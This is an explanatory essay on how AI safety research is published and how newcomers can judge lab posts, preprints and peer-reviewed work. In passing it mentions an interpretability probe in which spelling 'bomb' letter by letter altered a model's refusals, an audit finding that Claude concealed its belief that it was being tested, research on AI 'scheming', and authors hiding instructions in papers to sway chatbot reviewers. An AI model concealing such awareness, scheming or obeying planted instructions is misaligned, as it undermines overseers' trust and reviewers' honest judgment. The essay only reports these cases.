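# AI safety research on lab websites and preprint servers: how newcomers can tell what is current and reliable

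## How AI safety results are published, and what a newcomer needs from them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, whether because someone misuses a system or because the system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. The people who do this research work at universities, at non-profit institutes and at the companies that build the systems, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Often they do not start with an academic journal. Much of the work first appears on a company's website or as a preprint, which is a paper that its authors make public before peer review or without it. (Peer review is assessment by independent researchers whom a journal or conference appoints before it accepts a paper.)

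An experienced researcher in psychology or statistics who is new to AI safety can judge an experiment well enough, but can't easily tell how much weight to give a company web page or why computer scientists list conference papers as major publications.

### Language models, interpretability and post-training

Much current safety research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

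The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, which stay the same from one run to the next. Training is the process that sets them. Developers run the model on a huge collection of text and adjust the parameters, a little at a time, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. A statistician will recognise maximum-likelihood estimation. For a text of tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$, training lowers the quantity

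$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Activations are the numbers a model computes as intermediate results when it processes text. There are typically thousands for each token at each layer, and they change with every new text. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record all of them, but interpreting them is harder because a single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from these internal computations. One of its tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large set.

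A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. If a user asks it a question, it may continue with five more questions, because web pages contain many such lists. In a passage that appears in *Desired behaviors*, an article on ethics in machine learning, Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of objectives, because developers train the model to predict the next token of a web page, while users want it to follow instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training follows this first stage of training and shapes how the model answers and reasons. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model's parameters to make the preferred kind more likely.

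### Six routes to the public

Suppose a team at an AI company finds a pattern in a model's activations that appears shortly before the model states something false. The team could publish this result in six ways.

| Route | Who checks it beforehand | Time to appear | Can the text change later? | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | An editor and two or three referees | One to two years | Normally only through a published correction | DOI, volume and pages |
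| Machine-learning conference | Several reviewers for a programme committee | About seven months | Rarely, once the proceedings are out | Place in the proceedings, sometimes a DOI |
| arXiv preprint | A volunteer moderator, briefly | Hours to a few days | Yes, as a new numbered version | arXiv identifier and a DOI |
| Lab web publication | Colleagues, plus any outsiders the authors invite | Whenever the company chooses | Yes | Usually a web address |
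| Informal update | The authors' own team | Whenever the team chooses | Yes | Usually a web address |
| Forum post | Usually nobody | Minutes | Yes | A web address |

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a text. The times for journals and conferences are old, but good enough to compare with the other four rows. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman gave them in the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* (1999), and took them from a 1994 report.

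If the team chooses a journal, the editor sends the paper to referees and the authors revise it, perhaps several times. In *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (2011), Joseph Halpern and David Parkes say that other fields get certification and publicity from this process. Certification signals that the paper has reached a minimal level of competence. Publicity in a journal like *Science* or *Nature* extends to policy makers.

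Conference organisers announce a submission deadline well ahead, reviewers read the whole batch over the same few weeks, and the committee then accepts or rejects each paper. Papers have a page limit, and there is little time to polish them.

The quickest route that still leaves a proper scholarly record is arXiv, the free server where computer scientists post most of their preprints. According to arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted at noon on a Wednesday, US Eastern time, goes public at eight that evening, while one submitted at three on a Friday afternoon goes public on Monday evening. A moderator's query can delay either one. The paper gets its identifier when it is announced, and nobody can backdate it, so researchers use arXiv to prove who had an idea first.

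Authors can change an arXiv paper after it is announced, but under the rules in *To replace an article*, any change to the text creates a new version with its own number and date, and the earlier versions stay public. Withdrawing a paper also adds a version, which has a stated reason and no text, and leaves the older ones readable, as *Submission Version Availability* explains. An arXiv paper therefore has a fixed version, meaning a text that can no longer change or whose earlier states remain available under their own addresses. A link without a version number opens the newest version, which may differ a good deal from the one the citing author read.

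The remaining routes have no such common rules. A lab web publication is a research article that a company or institute posts on its own website, outside any journal or conference. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes a series of these called the Transformer Circuits Thread. Very careful readers may have checked such an article before release, but the authors or their employer chose them. An informal update is a short web note of preliminary results that its authors do not present as a finished paper. The team with the falsehood pattern might post three paragraphs and a graph months before the full article.

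Many safety researchers write on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Checking there starts after publication, in the comments. Some comments are as thorough as a referee's report, but many posts get none that thorough. A high vote count shows only that readers liked the post.

The same finding can appear through several of these routes. It may start as an informal update, reappear as a lab article with more experiments, go onto arXiv, and appear in conference proceedings a year later, by which time the title and even the list of authors may have changed. All four versions report one finding, so a newcomer can't count them as independent evidence for it.

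### What an arXiv moderator checks

arXiv screens papers but does not review them as a journal would. Its hundreds of volunteer moderators, who have advanced degrees in their subjects, check that a submission is in the right category and looks like scholarly work of interest to researchers. According to arXiv's page for *Volunteer Moderators*, these checks are quick, and a paper that looks acceptable goes up without any action from the moderator.

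Peer reviewers are supposed to read the methods, say what is wrong with them and recommend for or against publication. Moderators do not give authors feedback. Writers at Data & Society, a research institute, describe the arXiv filter as closer to "career review" than to peer review, because an experienced moderator can tell at a glance whether an author knows the field's literature and methods. This check will stop a paper claiming that Einstein was wrong, but it is unlikely to stop one by a competent author who tested forty hypotheses and reported only the one that worked.

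arXiv screens papers separately from journals and can decline a paper that a journal has already accepted. In computer science, however, arXiv now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, according to The Decoder. This rule does not apply to ordinary research papers, which make up most of what a newcomer will read.

A paper on arXiv may still have been peer reviewed. Paul Ginsparg, who founded the server, published a commentary on preprints in the *EMBO Journal* in October 2016 and posted it to arXiv the following June. The arXiv record for Ginsparg (2016) has two DOIs, one from arXiv and one that leads to the journal. Authors can add a journal reference to the record at any time without creating a new version, so the record is a good place to look first. An empty journal reference field is weak evidence that a paper is unpublished, because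 authors forget to fill it in.

### Why computer science treats conferences as journals

Computer science is the only field where conference publications play a central role, according to a German Research Foundation report cited in *Beyond Journals* (2026). In psychology, by contrast, a conference paper is usually a talk, and an ambitious researcher would not rest a career on it. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) describes peer-reviewed conferences as the primary venue for computing research, equal to journals or preferred to them, and gives acceptance rates below 20% as an example of how competitive they are. University colleagues in other fields still need to be told this. Swarthmore College's computer science department, for example, sends *Unique Considerations* to the college's tenure committee with each candidate's file,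 according to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*.

The 1999 memo by Patterson, Snyder and Ullman gave the standard justification for publishing at conferences rather than in journals. Conferences were faster, authors could present their work to peers, and each paper got four or five evaluations, compared with two or three at a journal. The extra evaluations are a weaker advantage than they look, because a conference reviewer with many papers and a deadline will write less about each one than a journal referee with months to spare. The memo's case was strongest for researchers who build and test systems. Those who prove theorems had a long tradition of later extending their conference papers for a journal.

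Computer science came to favor conferences less deliberately than the justification for them suggests. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021) traces this history through archives and interviews with eight professors who received their doctorates in 1980 or 1985. Conferences mattered from the start, because the field was small and its industrial researchers cared more about presenting nationally than about publishing in journals. Then the field grew faster than its journals, and conference proceedings had room for more papers. By the late 1980s, reviewed proceedings reached about as many readers as journals did, and subfields whose best work already appeared at conferences had no reason to switch. This is an undergraduate thesis with a small set of interviews, but the outcome it explains is not in doubt. Of the 4.9 million publications that Bouma-Sims counted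 in dblp, the main computing bibliography, 2.5 million were in conference proceedings.

A psychologist who skips conference papers will miss most of the peer-reviewed work on language models. It would also be a mistake to treat these papers exactly like journal articles, because their review is usually shorter than the rounds of revision that a good journal demands. *Beyond Journals* concedes that the conference model cannot replace that slower process.

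### Why researchers post preprints anyway

In *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in AI and human-computer interaction why researchers also post preprints when conferences are fast. The interviews lasted about an hour each. The participants were seven doctoral students, five professors, a postdoc, a master's student and a software engineer. Two members of the team then sorted the transcripts by theme.

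Five of the 15 researchers posted all their papers as preprints, and two had never posted any. Thirteen mentioned visibility as a consideration, and nine described preprinting as the norm in their community. Speed was also a frequent concern. Seven complained about how long peer review takes, and one professor had waited almost two years for an accepted article to appear online. Several feared that someone else would publish the same idea first. People who once posted a paper after acceptance now often post it on submission, a change helped by a major language-processing conference dropping its ban on doing so.

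These people still worried about quality, and ten of them named the lack of quality control as a drawback of preprints. But 11 complained about the quality or excessive strictness of peer review, and when asked which kind of paper was better, eight said neither was by default. The counts are imprecise because Zhou and colleagues list one doctoral student both among those eight and among the three who rated reviewed papers higher.

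The study had 15 participants, most with strong opinions on the subject, so it can show what reasons people have but not how common each reason is. It also covers academics almost exclusively. Its one remark about company labs is a plausible guess from a doctoral student outside them, who thought that labs had invested too much in their research to accept a rejection and the resulting loss of novelty.

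Lin and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, estimated in 2020 that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv eventually came out in a peer-reviewed venue. The share may well be different now, because the estimate predates the surge of AI papers that followed ChatGPT. It also doesn't help a newcomer judge a preprint that is three weeks old.

### What the newcomer needs

A psychologist or statistician who wants to use this literature to write a grant application, teach a seminar or start a collaboration needs to know which methods researchers in the subfield use today and which they have given up. They also need a reason to believe one result more than another that doesn't depend on knowing the authors. Finally, they need a text to cite that readers can still find in five years, in the same version.

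In the newcomer's own field, a recent review article in a good journal often provides all of this. In AI safety, the newest account of a method may be a company web page that has had no independent review and that the company can edit at any time, while a peer-reviewed paper with a permanent identifier may describe a method that its authors have since dropped.

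## The case for publishing directly on the web

Researchers who publish directly on a website know that they give up independent review, but they think the trade is worth making. The fullest argument for it comes from the editors of Distill, an online machine learning journal, who had tried publishing with independent review.

### What Distill was

Distill began informally in 2016 and became a formal journal the next year. Its articles were web pages that did things a PDF cannot. Gabriel Goh's article explained momentum, a standard trick for speeding up training, with diagrams whose settings the reader could change. Other articles included notebooks that let readers rerun and change the code in a browser. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Greydanus wrote that machine-learning papers were often badly written or soon out of date, and were hard to publish without a table of record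 scores, whereas Distill's editors cared about how a model worked.

Distill (2018) reported that its first 12 papers had drawn over a million readers and an average of 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of indexed journals. The editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes so little can be more selective. They ran peer review on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where readers could follow the exchange between reviewers and authors and see how an article had changed since publication.

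So Distill had readers and citations when its editors suspended it on 2 July 2021, for a year at first and perhaps indefinitely.

### Why the editors stopped

*Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) reports that the journal's founders had expected universities to give credit for explanations and interactive articles once a real journal published them. After four years, they thought that journal status made little difference, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones remained unconvinced. The obstacles to writing such articles were the slow work and the shortage of people who could both do the science and design the diagrams, rather than the lack of a journal.

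The essay has no data on hiring or promotion, so this claim is the editors' impression. It is more plausible in computer science, which already treats conference papers as major publications, than in other fields. A psychologist should probably assume that their own tenure committee has not been persuaded.

The volunteer editors also had a heavy workload. On some early articles, they spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and prose, on top of their regular jobs. Their role was awkward too, because they had to coach an author for weeks and then decide whether to reject the article. Some authors offered their editor co-authorship, which the editor had often earned but could hardly accept while remaining an independent judge.

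The editors also wrote a fair number of Distill's articles, because few other people wrote that kind of article. Critics saw this as self-promotion. Distill brought in outside editors to handle these conflicts, and still held back several editors' articles that it believed were worth reading. On an ordinary website, those articles would not have raised this suspicion, because nobody expects a website's owner to judge its contents impartially.

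Much of this is specific to Distill, since most journals keep running without their editors redrawing authors' diagrams. But the essay's points about reviewing apply to any journal.

### Faster review, and more of it for the papers that matter

Distill's editors granted that journal review can catch errors, save readers time, give junior researchers feedback and make competing groups answer each other's criticism. They doubted that it was the best way to get these benefits, given the burden it puts on everyone involved.

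Part of the Distill editors' argument is about incentives. In journal review, authors have the most at stake and the least control. The editor and reviewers have no particular reason to hurry, and the reviewers usually have too many papers to read. Many authors also send a draft to colleagues before they publish or submit it. They organise this informal review quickly because their own paper is waiting, and their colleagues are trying to improve the paper and don't have to decide whether to accept it. Distill's editors found that these comments were often more constructive and relevant as well. Distill's own review was also slow. Greydanus told future authors to expect it to take about twice as long as a conference's.

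These colleagues know the author, so they may hesitate to say that the main result is wrong. If they do say it, the author decides what to do about it. The essay relies on its writers' experience here and does not compare the errors each kind of review catches.

The editors also suspected that reviewers would catch more errors if they concentrated on controversial and important papers. For every paper where an error could harm the public, such as one about COVID, they reckoned there are thousands read only by the same few specialists a journal would ask to review them. Distill had some experience of more focused review from its discussion articles, in which researchers responded at length to a much-debated paper. Reviewers put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when they felt that the paper mattered and that their review would count as a scientific contribution.

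Publishing directly on the web only works if someone picks out the important papers and reviews them. The essay mentions that reviewers might organise separately from any publisher, but it has no plan for that. Without one, an important article on a website may get no more scrutiny than a trivial one.

Distill's editors expected most papers to end up self-published, either on one-off websites or on some equivalent of arXiv for interactive articles, with a few journal-like bodies remaining for special purposes. They gave the example of *World Models*, an article that David Ha and his collaborators published on its own site using Distill's free template.

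### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's interpretability researchers followed that example less than six months later. One of them, Chris Olah, had helped draft the Distill essay. According to the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team would previously have submitted its work to Distill, but adopted Ha's approach with the journal on hiatus. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models, and a circuit is a group of connected parts inside it that carry out a computation. The name also recalls a series on circuits that Distill ran from March 2020 to April 2021.

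The first items, published on 17 December 2021, were a set of exercises and some recorded talks. On the page for its *Transformer Circuit Videos*, Anthropic asked viewers to take them with "a big grain of salt" and warned that errors were very possible. The first full paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, followed five days later. An admiring forum post, *transformer circuits*, described the combination of paper and videos as an "interestingly novel format".

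RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed automatically relays new posts and lists them with dates up to July 2026. The counts below also include three later items, from August, October and December.

| Year | All items | Of these, informal "Circuits Updates" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from 17 December) | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 13 | 8 |
| 2025 | 19 | 7 |
| 2026 (to 3 December) | at least 9 | at least 3 |

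These totals make the output of finished research look larger than it was. Only one of the five items from 2021 was a paper, and two of the others were software tools. Of the 13 items from 2024, eight were informal updates, three were "preliminary notes", one was an essay on research style, and one, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, was a full paper. Two of the 2025 items are links to articles on another Anthropic blog.

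A journal would probably not print the most recent item. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A newcomer planning a grant application around the older aim would want to know this before submitting.

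### Full papers and lab-meeting remarks

A full paper on the Thread looks much like a long journal article. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presents a way to turn a model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone, and the researchers train the pair to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original. The paper has 20 authors, measurements on three Claude models, and case studies that the team checked with other methods.

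An informal update may be only a few paragraphs by two people. Each one opens with a request to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing "preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting". The wording is the same in the January edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and the October edition (2026). In 2018, Distill's editors worried that high standards were leading authors to hold back early results until they were polished, and publishing with this caveat addresses that worry.

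The January 2024 edition includes an inconclusive result that would otherwise have gone unpublished. The team had tried its feature-finding method on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, expecting an easy case. It found features that looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit. But to reproduce the network's activations accurately, the method needed either about as many features as images in the dataset, or many features active at once. The researchers could not tell whether they had found something real in the network or had just grouped similar images, and they moved on to language models. Another group considering the same starting point could save some months by reading this.

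A single update can also present some findings with more confidence than others. The same edition lists features from a larger, eight-layer model and compares the labels to "a biologist's field notes". The team had searched for features relevant to safety, so the list was not a random sample.

Updates can complicate a paper soon after it appears. In March 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to explain how to make a bomb. In that account, the model refuses once the idea of "making a bomb" appears in its computation. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described a prompt that did not fit this account. When the user spelled out "bomb" as separate letters, the model refused even though the traced computation showed no sign of that idea, and it also refused a harmless question about detecting a bomb. The researchers could not explain why. They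 added that some of the feature displays published with the paper were misleading because their examples came from too narrow a dataset.

The comparison with a lab meeting is imperfect. People at a lab meeting can interrupt, and they know which speakers tend to overstate their results. Anyone can open a web page, and a reader who follows a link to one result may never see the request at the top.

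### Comments and other groups' work

The Thread adopted some of Distill's openness about review. It publishes comments on its papers, both from people who reviewed early drafts and from readers who wrote in much later. Because late comments are easy to miss, the January 2024 update included a digest of new ones and a section on research by other groups. The April 2025, June 2026 and October 2026 editions have no digest, so readers who want the comments need to check the paper itself.

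Outsiders also influence the updates informally. Three days after the April 2025 edition came out, the Anthropic researchers added a discussion of two papers that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had pointed out to them. Both papers reported that features active on a large share of tokens tend to come in opposite pairs. The researchers found no such pairs when they checked their own features, probably because they had used a different kind of network to extract them.

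The quickest exchange began with a paper of 6 July 2026 that introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The technique uses a matrix that describes how small changes at one layer affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Researchers then posted an improved version, the R-lens, on LessWrong. By October, Anthropic had described a third version that included the R-lens improvement and also discarded the groups of positions that added mostly noise. The team released the code and a public demonstration. Conference review usually takes about seven months, so if the July paper had gone to a conference first, it would still have been under review in October.

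### How the labs label their blogs

Anthropic publishes its work in several places online. Its *Research* page listed 35 interpretability posts in December 2026, fewer than the 57 or more items on the Thread, so the page is incomplete. The alignment team, which trains and tests models for good behaviour, has a page there too, but also posts on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Articles on that blog can look like short papers, and their authors may hedge each finding separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in "about 1% or fewer of the cases we sampled", which is more informative to a statistician than a general warning.

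OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* labels all its posts "Informal updates from the OpenAI team". They include a technical method for choosing data to test a model's safety and an essay by Jakub Pachocki on the challenge of keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. The label is accurate, but it doesn't help readers tell measured results from opinions.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team posts its "GDM Interp Progress Updates" series on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In December 2025, the team used the series to announce a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues. The label "progress updates" is about as modest as OpenAI's. Forum members can reply directly under a post, and did so 41 times for this one, while Anthropic decides which comments to publish on the Thread.

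### Who decides what appears

The most serious objection to publishing directly on the web is that a company can leave an embarrassing result off its own site without readers ever knowing. Journals can't prevent this either, because referees see only what authors submit. Journals also promise independent decisions, so they look corrupt when insiders benefit, a problem Distill had with its editors' articles. Readers of a company's website know from the start who chose the contents.

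The labs have also published unflattering findings. Anthropic's *Alignment* page carries a report from October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Google DeepMind's series includes a post on negative results for sparse autoencoders. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new kind of autoencoder and reported that it did worse than the ordinary kind on one of two tests, 74% against 95%. Posts like these show that the sites are more than advertising, although readers can't tell from them how much the companies held back.

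Releasing code and models is a better answer, because it lets outsiders check a result without the company's help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained versions for several open models, which anyone can download. But their case studies include a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the method picked up signs that the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic does not release copies of Claude, so outsiders can repeat the method on other models but have to take the findings about Claude on trust.

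## The case for peer review and permanent publication

The main worry about research on a lab's website is that the company chooses both which results to publish and who checks them. Researchers who favour peer review want reviewers the company didn't choose and a final text that doesn't change after publication. Few of them think journals and conferences do this well, but they believe AI safety lost several useful things when researchers stopped relying on them.

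David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, made this case in a 2023 post on LessWrong. Krueger had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay from the AI news site Transformer, lists their three answers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, and they were too busy. Krueger concluded that funders should make their money conditional on work that outsiders can read and use. Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that groups who don't publish properly protect themselves from competition, because anyone interested in their topic has to talk to them first.

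### Finding earlier work and stating claims exactly

Much of the benefit of peer review comes before anyone reviews the paper. Authors who expect a sceptical expert to read their work have to find out what already exists so they can say what is new, and they have to state their claim precisely enough for the expert to challenge it. One of Krueger's supporters, who writes for both forums and journals, said that reviewed work demanded clearer thinking, and that referees would quickly reject many forum posts for repeating research their authors had never heard of.

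Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle human language, are similarly frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's computations step by step. The critics say these newcomers rarely engage with mainstream venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. A referee from the older field would have a good chance of recognising an old method under a new name, unlike a psychologist who reads only the newer papers.

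The strongest objection in the comments on Krueger's post was that getting results into a conference might halve the time some people have for research, and could do more damage if they started choosing topics that reviewers like. The same commenter said neuroscientists sometimes remarked that perhaps nobody except close collaborators and the referees had read their peer-reviewed papers in detail. Another commenter, who had recently moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, said that experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public, so everyone learns more from the posts.

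Krueger's supporters answered that authors do the work of publishing while other people get most of the benefit. Authors who ask only whether it is worth their own time will therefore publish too little. This is a good argument for writing things up properly, but it doesn't show that every result needs a referee. Several people on both sides of the discussion liked the compromise of writing a proper research paper and posting it on arXiv. This gives authors most of the discipline of academic writing without the wait for peer review, but nobody outside the team has to check the result.

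### A signal for people who don't know the authors

People in a small field can rely on reputation. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet. The Alignment Forum works similarly. Even people who work professionally on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, must earn the trust of existing members before they can join.

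Outsiders can't use any of this. Another person in the discussion of Krueger's post had shown forum articles to machine-learning researchers. Some had never heard of the author and assumed the author was unknown for good reason. Others couldn't connect the argument to any code or mathematics, so they couldn't tell whether it was wrong. If a respected journal had accepted the same articles, these readers would at least have known that someone competent had judged them worth publishing.

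Acceptance is a rough signal of a paper's quality, and rejection is even rougher because the top machine-learning conferences turn away plenty of sound work. A newcomer can give a paper some credit for passing review but shouldn't mark down a three-month-old preprint because it hasn't.

### Reviewers whom the company did not choose

AI companies review their papers before release, but often for reasons other than scientific quality. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. A former researcher there also said that claims about the benefits of AI had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This anonymous testimony comes from one or two people and concerns one company, but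 any company that sells AI would have the same incentive.

Independent institutes have a different problem, groupthink. An essay in Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, warns that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings will mistake agreement for truth. It quotes a paper on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. That paper compares the topic with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, and warns that a small group of overlapping authors, all worried about dangerous AI, may read too much into what models do. Colleagues from the same group are poorly placed to notice this, but a journal editor can send the work to a reviewer who doesn't share their worry.

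DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a preprint about its R1 reasoning model early in 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September. Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek’s R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM* reports that the published version's supplementary material disclosed the cost of training R1, about $294,000, for the first time. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek also described R1 in less human terms and added detail about its training data and safety. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall, worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Nature*'s editors made the general case for reviewing AI models in an unsigned editorial, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025).

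These were useful improvements, but they didn't end the argument about the paper. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, published later, criticizes the paper's methods, ethics and scientific claims.

### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, the AI researcher Stephen Casper predicted what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would contain. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, and Casper scored it against his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024). The table simplifies the wording of the predictions.

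| | What the paper would do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Turn hand-picked features up or down to test what they do | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tune a model through its features, and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
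| 5 | Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when it runs through the autoencoder | 20% | No |
| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data covered | 25% | No |
| 7 | Find and fix a new fault that the data did not cover | 5% | No |
| 8 | Use the autoencoder to detect anomalies without prior examples | 15% | No |
| 9 | Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No |
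| 10 | Make arbitrary edits to the model, not ones chosen because they looked easy | 5% | No |

For each prediction with probability $p$, the paper earned $1-p$ points if it did the thing and lost $p$ points if it did not. The total is therefore the number of things it did minus the number Casper expected:

$$3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper took this to mean that the paper had fallen short of expectations. The score is weak evidence for that, because everything he thought likely happened and everything he thought unlikely did not. The total is negative only because his probabilities for the seven unlikely items implied that one would happen on average, and none did. If the items were independent, the chance of that was about one in three.

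The pattern in the table is more informative than the score. The first three items show that the method finds features people can recognise and that changing them changes the model. Most of the others concern whether it can do a practical job, preferably better than existing methods. Casper thought the paper was "full of brilliant experiments" but that Anthropic had yet to show that the method was useful in this way.

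The paper got far more attention than that evidence justified. Anthropic and its employees promoted it widely, and *The New York Times* ran an article the same day. Casper also blamed Anthropic's presentation of its interpretability work for a policy memo's claim that the field had already solved its problem. He began to wonder whether "safety washing", or safety research done for publicity, explained the work better than practical safety did.

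Several commenters found this unfair. Anthropic's researchers had stated the method's limits in the paper and to the newspaper. The claim that the problem was solved came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, in letters to the UK Parliament and the US president. Casper called these points "basically fair" but still thought broad statements in Anthropic's papers had encouraged the misunderstanding. Another commenter noted that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but couldn't test whether the method still works on a much larger model.

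A year later, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* resolved to no. The bet was on whether researchers had publicly achieved at least eight of the ten items on a comparable model. The person who set the question presumed they had not after inviting counter-arguments, so the result is a weak test of what the method could do by then.

The paper did not cite earlier work on "interpretability illusions", which are explanations of a model that look convincing but mislead. Casper thought peer review normally reduces problems like this. A referee could have asked for those citations, and for a comparison with other methods, as a condition of acceptance. Casper could only ask after publication, when Anthropic was free to ignore him. But readers could see his criticism on the day the paper came out, whereas most referees' reports are never published.

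### A record that stays the same

Journals also produce a final text that later authors can cite without worrying that it will change. arXiv offers a stable text without peer review, and papers on lab websites often have neither.

Peer review and permanent publication matter more once papers build on each other. Suppose a preprint reports that a new training method improves reasoning. Four preprints then cite it and propose refinements, and a sixth cites those four and describes the original gain as well established. Six papers now appear to support the claim, although nobody outside the first team may have tested it. If that team had instead published on a web page and later corrected it, readers might not be able to find the statement that the later papers relied on.

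Many heavily cited AI papers have not been peer reviewed. The technical report on Qwen2.5, a widely used family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a preprint with more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar. When a model can be downloaded, competing groups often start testing claims about it within days. Peer review is most valuable for claims these groups can't test because the data or the model is private, as long as the referees can see more than the public can.

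### The Alignment Journal

The most ambitious attempt to bring peer review to the field is the Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected authors to submit in September 2026. Two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run its operations. Eight senior editors, including the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London, make the scholarly decisions. Philanthropic funds pay for the journal. It has some ties to AI companies, since one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind and one of the seven advisers works at OpenAI, although advisers do not normally handle papers.

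The founders of the Alignment Journal think that expert attention is scarce and badly distributed. In their April 2026 plans, they argued that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, while conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Forums are quick, but often only the most popular posts get in-depth expert review.

Their main remedy is to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer would receive $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent report, and another $100 for each week the report arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary report on a 20-page paper delivered a week early would earn $600. Researchers can also nominate themselves to review a paper that interests them. Reviewers stay anonymous during review, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts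 the paper.

One reviewer also writes a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, which would help newcomers more than a bare acceptance does. The founders tried this at a 2025 conference. According to one paper's abstract, general abilities "emerge abruptly" once an AI model is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained three things missing from the abstract: the result came from a simplified mathematical model in which nothing actually learns, the paper did not explain the sudden jump, and nobody yet knew which parameter values were realistic.

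Accepted papers will have a DOI and a permanent version of record, and authors must also post a preprint. But the journal's editors mainly want theory. They intend to decline benchmark papers, as well as interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would probably have declined *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They do welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced models, but most of what the labs post on their websites will still need reviewers elsewhere.

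### Few reviewers, slow reviews

The usual objection to peer review is that most of the reviewers AI safety needs don't exist or don't have time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety institute Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Reviewing is also hard and unpaid, and some academics now hand it to ChatGPT. This became so common that ICML, a major machine-learning conference, condemned it and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell chatbots to review them favourably.

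Many reviewers also come from neighbouring fields. They may recognise a borrowed method or a bad statistical test, but are less likely to know that a particular measurement fails on a particular kind of model. Someone who does know is quite likely to be a friend or competitor of the authors, so editors must often choose between independence and expertise.

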